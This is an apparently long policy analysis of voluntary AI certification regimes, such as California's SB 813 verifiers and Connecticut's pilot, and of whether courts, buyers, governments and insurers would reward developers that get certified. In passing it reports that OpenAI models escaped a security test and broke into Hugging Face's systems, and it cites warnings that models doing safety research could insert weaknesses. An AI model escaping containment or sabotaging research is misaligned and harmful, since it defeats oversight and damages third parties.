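Fathom had expected a change like this, and in October 2025 Freedman told Axios that the next version of the bill would change the type of legal protection companies received. In Connecticut, an amendment to an AI bill added a verification pilot and removed a safe harbour programme. Legislators in both states were willing to set up a system of verifiers but not to give certified companies much protection in return.

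### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut's pilot is set to run from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031 under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). That act repealed an earlier 2026 version of the pilot, in Public Act 26-15, and replaced it with similar provisions, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026). The earlier version was to run from 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2030, according to the same office's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026).

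The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs. Each applicant chooses which harms it will cover, proposes an acceptable level of risk and explains how it will measure that risk. An approved IVO must have procedures for reassessing a model that changes materially, for example because the developer trains it on different data or intends it for a different use. Companies' participation must be transparent to the public, so outsiders should be able to see who has joined.

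A company can use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, and only if the case concerns a harm that the IVO's approved programme covers. A certificate for resistance to cyberattacks would not help a developer whose chatbot gave someone dangerous medical advice. If the attorney general or a state agency brings an enforcement action, the certificate is inadmissible and creates no presumption or defence.

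A company loses even this benefit if it acted recklessly, materially misled the IVO or failed to make a correction that the IVO required. These exceptions should make the pilot less attractive to a developer that wants the certificate but does not intend to fix anything. They could be awkward to apply because a judge may have to decide whether a company was reckless before the jury can hear evidence that it was careful.

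The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, and may consider the extent of industry participation. The evaluation could produce the first official count of participants in a state-approved scheme. But it will cover at most 15 months, and low participation might reflect the modest legal benefit more than a dislike of being audited.

### Pressure on developers that stay out

Certification can also weaken the defense of a developer that does not have it. Once several developers pass independent audits, an injured person's lawyer can ask why the defendant never had one. *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that audits would not need to be common for this argument to work, since only one tug company in that case had supplied radios. The lawyer could also use the Hand formula, under which an audit that costs $5 million is worth having if it cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by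 half a percentage point.

The defendant could reasonably answer that the radio was a proven device, whereas auditors are still working out how to test frontier models. The injured person would also have to show that an audit would have found the fault and that the developer would then have fixed it, just as the cargo owners needed evidence that the captains would have turned back. Both answers should get weaker as audits improve and become more common.

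The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, raised this problem while California legislators were finishing SB 813. In a letter dated 25 August, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), the group warned that telling courts to consider audits could put "substantial practical pressure" on companies to get audited defensively. Audits would then be voluntary in name only. The group also complained that the bill did not explain who would "identify" the standards that courts would consider, or how a court should decide whether a standard applied to a given case.

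It asked for a clause saying that the lack of an audit, a decision not to hire an IVO, or a failure to follow an identified standard should not "independently" establish negligence, fault or liability.

The enacted law covers only part of this. Under section 8898.4(a), the law does not establish liability "solely" for failing to comply with a standard. Audits remain optional, but the law does not specify how courts should treat a company's decision to go without one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had described a nearly identical clause in the June text, so the "solely" clause was not a concession to the letter.

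The clause should make it hard to argue that missing a standard is negligence per se. It doesn't change the ordinary rules on custom, so a lawyer could still present a missing audit as one of several signs of carelessness. The group's own wording would probably have allowed that too, because if the developer had also ignored its staff's warnings, the missing audit would not "independently" establish anything.

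A law that does little for certified developers could still lead a reluctant one to join if it makes staying out more expensive. Joining costs the riskiest of the three invented firms $55 million a year and brings in $36 million of business. Suppose a certificate takes 5% off its $80 million liability bill. The benefit rises to $40 million, and the firm still stays out. Suppose lawyers also start using missing audits against uncertified firms, which adds 20% to those firms' liability bills. Joining then saves the firm another $16 million, so the benefit reaches $56 million and it joins.

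Developers have little reason to feel this pressure yet, because a court could hardly blame a company for not hiring a kind of verifier that did not exist.

### Earlier opt-in defences in Ohio and Texas

Ohio has offered businesses a similar bargain over data security since 2018. If hackers steal personal information and the victims sue, a business has an affirmative defence to the claim that its security was unreasonable. To use it, the business must show that it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, but it does not need a certificate. Utah adopted a comparable defence in 2021. Connecticut passed a weaker law the same year that protects complying businesses only from punitive damages.

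Ohio's legislators also dealt with the objection that the software companies later raised in California. Their act declares that it does not create a minimum standard and should not be read to impose liability on businesses that fall short of the frameworks. This goes further than California's "solely" clause, although a court could still consider common security practices under ordinary negligence law.

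The Ohio defence does not seem to have produced a well-known ruling in a business's favour. That is weak evidence that it has failed, because it may have discouraged some lawsuits or lowered some settlements, and neither effect would appear in a judgment. The defence also offers little help in predicting who would join an AI scheme, because businesses do not enrol in advance and so there is no list of participants to compare with other businesses.

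Texas's AI law, in force since 1 January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or a similar one. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so the defence does not apply when an injured person sues for negligence. Connecticut's pilot, by contrast, helps companies in private lawsuits but not in cases brought by the state. A developer could follow NIST's framework for protection in Texas and still not count as verified in Connecticut.

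The Texas law is too new for courts to have applied it much. The Texas and Ohio laws both let companies claim protection without an outside check beforehand, which makes them cheaper to use than certification. A developer that can get similar protection by following a framework on its own has less reason to pay a verifier.

### Which developers a legal shield attracts

Immunity protects a company that barely passed as fully as one that passed easily, so it appeals most to companies with large liability bills, as in the three-firm example. Evidence of an audit is worth more to a company whose audit went well, so a rule like California's should appeal more to careful developers. But the reward may be too small to influence anyone's decision.

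A strong liability shield may be worth more to developers than average liability costs suggest. Ball points out that courts have awarded very different damages for similar injuries, and he worries that a single bad ruling could set the American AI industry back by months. A developer that fears an unpredictable verdict might pay more for immunity than it expects to save in a typical year. Immunity could therefore attract careful companies as well as careless ones, particularly those with the most money to lose.

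Exceptions to a liability shield can deter some developers who would otherwise seek certification. Under the March 2025 text of SB 813, even a reckless company could have relied on its certificate. Ball's exception for recklessness and gross negligence would have removed much of the benefit for such a company, if injured people could prove what it had done.

Ball expects courts to hold developers of open-weight models to something close to strict liability, because a company that keeps its model on its own servers can always apply more safeguards than one that lets people download it. Open-weight developers might therefore gain the most from a liability shield but also have the most trouble qualifying for one. Ball suggests that they could have their own standards and verifiers. This would make it easier for them to join, but buyers would need to know that an open-weight developer's certificate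 did not mean the same thing as other developers' certificates.

A shield can also change what companies do after joining. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff argued that under the March 2025 text, certified developers would have little economic reason to do more than the certificate required. A business using a certified model would even have reason not to look for dangers, since it could lose its protection only if someone proved intentional misconduct. The three-firm example does not allow for a careful developer that joins such a scheme and then becomes less careful.

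### Can injured people obtain audit reports?

An injured person can probably obtain an audit report in many cases. Before an American trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other (discovery). Companies can withhold confidential legal advice and, in most circumstances, material they prepared because of a lawsuit. An audit that a developer commissions to get a certificate has an ordinary business purpose, so neither exception fits it well.

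Hiring a consultant through lawyers may not protect the consultant's report from disclosure in a lawsuit. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach to customers who were suing over it. The court concluded that the bank would have wanted much the same report even if nobody had sued. A certification audit would be even harder to withhold, since it normally happens before any accident.

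SB 813 does not make audit reports confidential in court. An IVO's annual report to the state covers its own methods, governance and funding rather than its findings at each company, so the public would learn little from it. But the state must consider poor record-keeping when deciding whether to suspend an IVO, so an IVO should usually have records that a lawyer could request. Trade associations opposing another California bill wanted auditors to keep business information confidential "unless legally compelled to disclose", and a court order would meet that exception. Judges can limit who sees trade secrets, which protects a developer from its competitors but not from the person suing it.

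The Illinois bill would require developers to publish summaries of their mandatory audits. The full reports, which list material failures to comply, would go to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. A lawyer who saw signs of a problem in a summary could ask a court for the full report.

A developer that relies on its certificate at trial also invites questions about how it obtained the certificate. In Connecticut, an injured person could have the certificate excluded by showing that the company misled the IVO or ignored a required correction, and the best evidence of either would be in the IVO's files. The risk is small if the developer fixed what the auditors found and serious otherwise.

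Legislators could make the audit reports privileged, as Oregon did for companies' voluntary environmental audits in 1993. More developers with something to hide might then agree to an audit, and some would fix the problems it found. But people injured by the remaining faults would lose some of their best evidence, and a developer could show a jury its certificate while withholding the report behind it. A narrower rule could protect the report only for developers that corrected the problems and did not use the certificate in court.

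## Do customers, governments and investors reward certification?

A California court can give an audit as little weight as it likes, so most of a developer's reason to join would have to come from B, the commercial benefit of a certificate. In the three-firm example, B was $36 million a year for every developer. In practice, B depends on whether a developer's customers want proof of safety, and what kind of safety they mean.

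### Business customers

Large companies routinely ask software suppliers for proof of their security. Before a bank buys software that will handle its data, its security team sends the supplier a questionnaire that may have hundreds of questions about encryption, staff access and backups. A supplier with many customers would have to answer much the same questions repeatedly. To shorten the process, it pays an accounting firm for a SOC 2 report, which describes the supplier's security controls and gives the auditor's opinion of them.

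The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria for SOC 2 reports. Every report covers security, and the supplier can add other subjects, such as privacy. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year, and lists the auditor's tests and any failures. The result is formally an auditor's opinion, but buyers use it like a certificate, and some will not sign a contract without it.

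PitchBook (2026), a company that researches private firms for investors, put businesses at 80% of Anthropic's revenue in June, with more than 1,000 of them paying over $1 million a year. If a certificate saved Anthropic $10,000 of staff time a year on each of those 1,000 customers, it would be worth at least $10 million a year, even without new sales. But SOC 2 reports already provide much of this saving, so a new certificate would add value only by answering questions that SOC 2 doesn't cover.

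Buyers have new questions about AI, and auditors have started selling assessments to answer them. Schellman (2026), an auditing firm, announced in February that it had become the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and claimed that one-off risk assessments were slowing companies' purchases. The AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) have since launched a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes it as the accountants' usual review of controls plus technical tests of the agent, repeated every quarter. Desai runs Schellman, which sells this kind of work, but quarterly retesting does address a weakness of certificates for products that change every few weeks.

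So far, the publicity from certification has gone to companies that build on AI models. KPMG (2026) announced in August that it was the first of the four biggest accounting firms to earn an AIUC-1 certificate. The certificate covers one KPMG product, which went through more than 900 tests for faults such as made-up answers and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an agent.

Several frontier developers hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which concern how a company manages its AI work. In November 2024, Amazon's cloud division announced a certificate covering four of its AI services, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. Google and Microsoft have certificates for particular cloud and office products. Each certificate applies only to the activities it lists.

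These badges provide little information about catastrophic risk. A hospital that buys a chatbot wants to know whether it will leak patients' records or invent a dosage. It has much less reason to pay for evidence that the same model would refuse to help a stranger make a pathogen, because nearly all the victims would be outside the hospital. Schellman's announcement credits AIUC-1 to a group of more than 60 corporate security leaders, so the standard naturally deals with the problems they face at work.

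Buyers may care less about the quality of the checking than about having a report on file. Accounting firms review each other's SOC 2 work, and according to CertPro, a compliance business, the AICPA planned to expand its oversight of those reviews from June 2026, amid a wider discussion about automation and auditors' scepticism. Desai has a similar worry about the September 2026 agreement between large AI companies and the White House. It calls for outside assessments but doesn't define who is qualified to do them, so two developers could keep the same promise with very different levels of rigour. Customers cannot sensibly pay more for an assessment if they don't know what it involved.

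### Evidence that certificates raise sales

The best evidence on whether buyers reward certification comes from other markets. In an experiment for *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015) sold the two most popular coffees in 26 stores of an American grocery chain, sometimes with a Fair Trade label and sometimes with a generic label that carried no ethical message. Sales were almost 10% higher with the Fair Trade label. Since the researchers controlled which label shoppers saw, the difference is unlikely to reflect better coffee or more conscientious stores.

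Fair Trade is a useful comparison because it mainly benefits farmers rather than coffee drinkers. Some customers evidently care about harm to other people, though a higher price can deter them. Sales held steady when the researchers raised the price of the more expensive coffee by 8%, but a 9% increase on the cheaper one cut its sales by 30%. Two coffees on a shelf are also much closer substitutes than two frontier models. A programmer who finds one model clearly better at writing code may not switch to another because it is certified.

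A certificate's value also depends on who else has one. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2015), in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, compared nearly identical listings on eBay's British site from sellers with and without its "top rated" badge. The badge increased demand most when few competitors had it and when the seller had a short track record. If AI buyers behave similarly, the first developer to get certified would gain more than the fifth, and a start-up would gain more than OpenAI. In an earlier version of the three-firm example, each rival that stayed out made joining more expensive, but the eBay result suggests it would also make joining more valuable.

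The closest parallel to ISO/IEC 42001 is ISO 9001, an older certificate for how companies manage quality. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. Adopters were more likely to survive, and the sales of those that survived grew faster. This is weaker evidence than the coffee experiment, because a company that expects to grow may seek a certificate in preparation.

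Even a tiny effect on sales could be worth a lot to the largest developers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's application to sell shares to the public, reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion a year. If Anthropic kept 40 cents of each extra dollar, a certificate that raised its sales by 0.13% would bring in about $36 million. Nobody could detect a change that small in a company whose revenue had just grown 45% in three months, so the lack of any measured effect on AI sales is poor evidence that certificates don't pay.

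### Government buyers

American federal agencies already require some outside checks before they buy AI, but these concern security. The main one is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which assesses cloud services against common security requirements. A developer that wants to sell an online model to the government has a strong reason to go through it.

Two 2025 memos from the White House Office of Management and Budget set rules for how agencies buy AI, and neither gives preference to developers that have an independent certificate for catastrophic risk. In April, the office told agencies to avoid dependence on a single supplier and to stop suppliers from training public models on government data without consent. In December, it told them to require that language models be truthful and ideologically neutral.

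California has also become stricter with suppliers. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that an executive order requires AI companies seeking state contracts to address risks such as bias, civil rights violations and harmful content. Once the state has designated an IVO, it could favor companies the IVO has audited when awarding contracts. That would give companies a financial reason to be audited under SB 813 without offering them legal protection.

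### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, punished Anthropic for keeping limits on how customers could use its model. The department is the largest buyer in the American government, and the dispute is the clearest test so far of whether governments reward caution.

Outside checks helped Anthropic at first. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the department vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025, Anthropic's model Claude received FedRAMP High authorisation. A month later, the department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal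 autonomous warfare, and nobody at the department treated these restrictions as a security risk.

In autumn 2025, the US Defense Department told Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. In February, he told Anthropic's representatives that the department could choose among many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

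Days later, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared that the full restrictions would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. These forecasts come from Anthropic's evidence in a lawsuit, where it had a strong incentive to emphasise the damage.

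The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and ruled against the ban and one of the two supply chain designations. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, made under a different law, by two to one on 25 September. The majority considered Hegseth's decision reasonable and took seriously his fear that an overly constrained model might shut down in the middle of a military operation.

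Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, based on how it had handled three earlier cases. The blacklisting stands for now, and lawyers in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggest that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products altogether.

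Governments can reward some safety measures and penalize others. Most certification schemes check a developer's testing, security and internal controls, and Anthropic's checks of that kind had helped it win the department's business. The dispute was about restrictions on the customer. A standard that required developers to forbid certain uses, or to cut off customers who broke the rules, could conflict directly with the "any lawful use" clause. A developer would then have to choose between the certificate and military contracts. A standard limited to testing would avoid this problem but leave out some of the precautions people might most want.

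More checking would probably not have helped Anthropic either. By the time of Lin's ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than similar models, and its case rested on distrust of the company. NASA and the National Security Agency still began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in the spring, according to news reports that the court cites. This suggests that a developer with an exceptionally capable model can get some government business with or without certification.

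### Consumers, staff and investors

The public responded very differently from the Pentagon. Claude topped Apple's American chart of free apps on the weekend after Trump's ban. Some new users probably approved of Anthropic's position, but others may only have heard of Claude for the first time, and a chart position doesn't show whether they kept using it. They were also reacting to a very public fight with the president, and an audit certificate would probably not attract as much attention.

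Employees may care more about safety than the average customer does. Thirty-eight people who work in AI told Judge Lin's court that punishing Anthropic would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. A reputation for caution might explain part of this gap, but so might Anthropic's rapid growth. Neither figure measures how engineers, who can judge a company's habits from friends who work there, would respond to a certificate.

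Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before selling shares to the American public, appeared on 26 October. It commits Anthropic to balancing shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of AI. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 in the filing of SpaceX, a rival. The page count does not measure danger, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves if shareholders later complain that they were not warned.

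In the filing, Anthropic warns that its models could develop faster than its safeguards, which could lead to incidents, government intervention and damage to its reputation. It also lists a serious incident at another frontier developer as a risk to its own business. Certification might help with the second risk if customers took it as a sign that Anthropic was different from the company that had the incident. But if the public blamed the whole industry, Anthropic would gain more from getting its riskiest rival certified than from being certified itself.

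*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing also warns the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic is telling investors that too little caution could hurt its reputation, and that one of its best-known acts of caution may already have done so.

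Analysts are similarly ambivalent. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes safety as central to the company's brand and advises investors to look for information about incidents, testing and monitoring, and to watch whether stronger safeguards slow product releases. PitchBook scored Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 in June using five measures, including revenue quality and capital efficiency. None of the five is specifically about safety or outside assessment. There is no sign yet that investors would value a developer more highly for having a certificate.

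Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic is willing to embed outside evaluators in the company whatever its competitors do, but wants other measures to slow AI development only if they apply to the whole industry. After Governor Newsom signed SB 813, CIO Dive reported, OpenAI called California's laws a step in the right direction but said it would prefer the federal government to require independent technical assessments. A developer that expected a certificate to win customers from its rivals would have some reason to keep the scheme voluntary. OpenAI's preference suggests that it does not expect much of an advantage, although it may simply want to avoid different rules in every state.

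### Which developers these incentives reach

These commercial incentives are strongest for developers that sell through contracts to large companies and public bodies, which have staff to ask for evidence and can refuse to sign without it. Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from companies, is one such developer, as are the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They already hold several of the available certificates, so they would probably add another if enough customers asked for it.

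A developer that sells mainly to the public gains much less from a certificate, because consumers do not send security questionnaires. The coffee experiment suggests that a simple label could still influence some consumers, but they would first have to recognise it, and no AI certificate is nearly as familiar as Fair Trade.

Open-weight models weaken the incentive in another way. A company can download one and run it on its own computers without signing a contract with the developer. If it rents the model from a cloud provider instead, it will probably ask the provider for a SOC 2 report. That report covers the provider's servers and staff and has little to do with how the developer trained the model or what the model might help people do.

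Foreign developers with large home markets can also ignore American buyers' preferences. A Chinese company that sells mainly to Chinese businesses would gain little from a California audit, particularly if political distrust kept it out of American contracts whatever the auditors found. It might still want a certificate to show customers in other countries, but ISO/IEC 42001 would be more useful for that than anything an American state created, because it is an international standard.

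The largest gap in customer pressure may be at developers that do respond to customers, because the models they keep for internal use have no buyers to ask about them. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its filing that its models do a growing share of its coding and safety research, and that misbehaviour in this work could introduce weaknesses into future models. Customers would eventually be affected, but a questionnaire about the product they are buying is unlikely to uncover the problem.

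For the biggest developers, certificates will also have to compete with audits required by law. StateScoop reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's audit bill in July. Once developers publish summaries of those yearly audits, customers will be able to read them for free, and a voluntary certificate will be worth paying for only if customers can learn something more from it.

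## Would insurers make certification worthwhile?

An insurer has a stronger reason than most customers to care whether a developer is safe, because the insurer pays when something goes wrong. If insurers charged certified developers less, or refused to cover uncertified ones, a certificate could be worth having even where courts and buyers ignored it.

### How an insurer could use a certificate

A company that wants liability insurance describes its business and safeguards to an underwriter, who assesses risks for the insurer. The underwriter decides whether to offer a policy, what yearly premium to charge, the most the policy will pay (its limit) and which harms it won't cover (its exclusions).

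The simplest way for an insurer to use a certificate is to refuse cover to companies without one. It could instead offer certified companies a discount, or narrow an exclusion, for example by covering certified systems under a policy that otherwise excludes all harm from AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank report that Fathom sponsored, suggests that California's insurance commissioner could encourage insurers to offer certified companies lower premiums or restored cover.

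Losing cover could cost a developer far more than losing a discount, because the insurer might refuse a large claim on the grounds that the certificate had lapsed or did not apply to the latest version of the model. Developers that change their models every few weeks would want the policy to specify when this could happen.

Insurers want certificates because they face two problems. One is adverse selection, where the riskiest customers are often the most eager to buy cover. The other is moral hazard, where people take less care once someone else will pay for their mistakes.

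The three invented firms show how a certificate helps with adverse selection. Their expected liability bills are $10 million, $30 million and $80 million a year. An insurer that cannot tell them apart must charge each the average, $40 million, to cover its claims. Suppose each firm would pay up to one and a half times its expected bill to avoid the uncertainty. The careful firm would pay at most $15 million, so it goes uninsured. The other two have an average bill of $55 million, but the middling firm would pay at most $45 million, so it leaves too. The insurer is left with the riskiest firm and must charge it $80 million.

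If the insurer could rely on an audit, it could offer the careful firm a policy for $10 million, $30 million less than before. But the firm would have paid at most $15 million, so it gains only $5 million, which just covers the fixed cost of getting certified.

The certificate would be worth much more if a law made all three firms buy insurance. The careful firm would save the full $30 million. The other two would each face a premium of $55 million. The middling firm could save $25 million, exactly what certification costs it, by proving that its own bill was only $30 million. The riskiest firm would pay $80 million and still have little reason to join. Even if the certificate brought it $36 million of extra business, its improved safeguards would have to cut its premium by $19 million to make joining worthwhile.

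Moral hazard arises after the firm has bought its policy. Suppose a safeguard costs $4 million a year and prevents $6 million of claims. An insured firm might skip it, since the savings would go to the insurer. The insurer can make the firm pay the first part of any loss, or cut the premium once a verifier confirms the safeguard is in place. A yearly check leaves the firm a long time to let the safeguard lapse, so AIUC-1's quarterly tests suit insurers better.

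Liability shields reduce developers' need for insurance. A developer with complete immunity would have no liability to insure, and one that did not expect to be sued would have little reason to buy a policy. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a state policy paper, that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause unless the law also holds them liable.

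### The market in late 2026

Insurers have mostly responded to AI by trying not to cover it. More than 60 American insurance groups have filed to exclude AI from business policies, according to CSIS, and by April 2026 state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an accusation alone could remove a company's cover.

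A filing lets an insurer exclude AI, but some insurers may not do so. AIG, for example, obtained approval but said it had no current plans to apply the exclusion. But trade journalists reported in November that exclusions were spreading. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, found them in both general liability policies and those covering professional mistakes. The law firm Fenwick explains that insurers may narrow cover through a new definition or a question on the application form instead of a clause labelled as an AI exclusion, so companies can easily miss the change.

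Many older policies cover AI only because they do not mention it, which insurers call silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is of this kind. Its lead author works for AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1, which sells an alternative to silent cover, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* notes that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign. However common it is, silent cover gives developers no reason to get certified, because an insurer that has not priced a risk cannot offer a discount on it.

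A small specialist market offers explicit cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 and pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. AIUC goes furthest in tying insurance to certification. Fortune (2025) reported at AIUC's launch that the company planned to combine a standard, independent audits and insurance priced according to the system's safety.

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents for jobs such as customer support, was the first company to take out an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. Its agents went through 5,835 tests, many modelled on real failures, in 14 categories of risk. The policy covers mistakes such as giving a customer false information. ElevenLabs tells its customers that agents built on its platform are up to 75% of the way to their own certificates, so it evidently regards certification as a selling point. But it has not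 published its premium, so outsiders cannot tell how much the certificate saved it.

All this cover is small compared with what a frontier developer could owe. Anthropic, for example, settled a copyright case over books for $1.5 billion, though that case did not involve an accident.

| Cover | Highest reported limit | Share of a $1.5 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla, a specialist AI insurer | $25 million | Under 2% |
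| AIUC | $50 million | About 3% |
| OpenAI's policy for emerging AI risks | About $300 million | 20% |

### What frontier developers buy

OpenAI buys outside insurance through the broker Aon, but its reported limit of $300 million is far below the multibillion-dollar claims it faces. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's policies did not fully cover its copyright settlement. Anthropic has also promised some customers unlimited compensation for certain losses. In its share-sale filing, it warns that its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). According to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026), Anthropic also says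 in the filing that even the whole insurance industry might lack the money or expertise to cover a catastrophe.

Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company that a firm owns and uses to insure itself. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks since the 2010s. A captive can pass some of the risk on to outside insurers, but the parent company bears the rest. The captive has little need for a certificate showing how careful its parent is, although the outside insurers might ask for one.

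Developers also pass risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. These terms do not bind people who never signed them. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no contract with OpenAI. Hugging Face asked for $100 million of computing power to strengthen the community's defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its report in September. It is unclear whether ordinary cyber policies cover this kind of attack, since some may define a "user" as an employee or contractor.

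A discount on today's insurance policies would probably not persuade a frontier developer to get certified. Suppose a developer pays an annual premium of $15 million, or 5% of a $300 million coverage limit, and certification lowers that premium by 20%. The developer would save $3 million a year, which is less than the $5 million fixed cost in the three-firm example and trivial for a company with billions in revenue.

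Access to a much higher coverage limit would be more attractive. But insurers keep limits low largely because one faulty model could harm thousands of their customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Certification might make such a mistake less likely, but if one happened, the losses would still occur all at once. Trout and colleagues think policies worth billions are possible by 2030 if the industry cooperates, but for now they advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the underlying models. A start-up's agent could then be certified and insured but not covered for faults in the frontier model it runs on.

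### The precedent of cyber insurance

Insurers did something similar with hacking. They began selling narrow cyber policies in the late 1990s, then removed cyber losses from their general policies and sold separate cover for them. That market took about 20 years to mature, and claims from large data breaches between 2013 and 2017 helped it do so.

Cyber insurance grew without doing much to improve security, according to a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that CSIS summarises. Insurers competed on price and coverage, asked shallow questions about security and enforced their requirements inconsistently. They also reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped finance further attacks. An insurer that insisted on thorough checks risked losing customers to a rival that did not, and a strict verifier of AI developers might face the same risk.

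Insurers became stricter after ransomware claims surged around 2020. Many refused to cover companies that let staff log in with only a password. This suggests insurers can enforce a standard once their losses are large enough, but frontier AI might cause its worst loss before insurers have learned what to require.

Insurers have done better in medicine. Trout and colleagues describe a project that pooled malpractice claims from anaesthesia, used them to find safer practices, and helped reduce deaths and premiums. Anaesthetists do similar work on large numbers of patients, so their mistakes form patterns. But there are only a few frontier developers, and each new model can fail in ways the last one did not.

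Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, which began in 2014, combines certification with insurance. It checks five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, limits on access and defences against malware. An assessor reviews a company's answers to a questionnaire for the basic certificate, and also tests its systems for Cyber Essentials Plus. Smaller British organisations that certify their whole business can get £25,000 of cyber insurance with the certificate.

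The British government says that organisations with these protections make 92% fewer insurance claims. Certification may not have caused this difference, because companies that choose it are probably more careful to begin with. Suppose certification has no effect, and careful companies make one claim a year for every 100 policies while careless ones make ten. If every certified company is careful and nine in ten uncertified companies are careless, uncertified companies will make 9.1 claims per 100 policies and certified companies will make 89% fewer.

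The free insurance could distort the comparison further, because small businesses that received a policy automatically may suffer fewer attacks than large ones or forget that they can claim. Still, researchers at Lancaster University found that the protections would fully or partly block nearly all of the common internet vulnerabilities they examined, so some effect from the programme is plausible. Comparing claims before and after certification, among companies that got certified only because a government contract required it, would provide better evidence than the 92% figure.

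If certified companies claim less, an insurer can charge them less, even if the certificate merely identifies companies that were already careful. But a legislature that wants fewer accidents has to know whether certification changed anyone's behaviour. Good protection against ordinary hackers may also be weak evidence that a company is protected against AI incidents. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, says that standard cyber protections did not help in 92% of AI incidents (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

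### Mandatory liability insurance

Some critics of voluntary certification would make insurers the verifiers. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that governments require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. He argues that letting developers choose and pay their verifiers creates a conflict of interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could shop around for the agency that would give their securities the best rating, and Weil expects developers to look for lenient verifiers in the same way.

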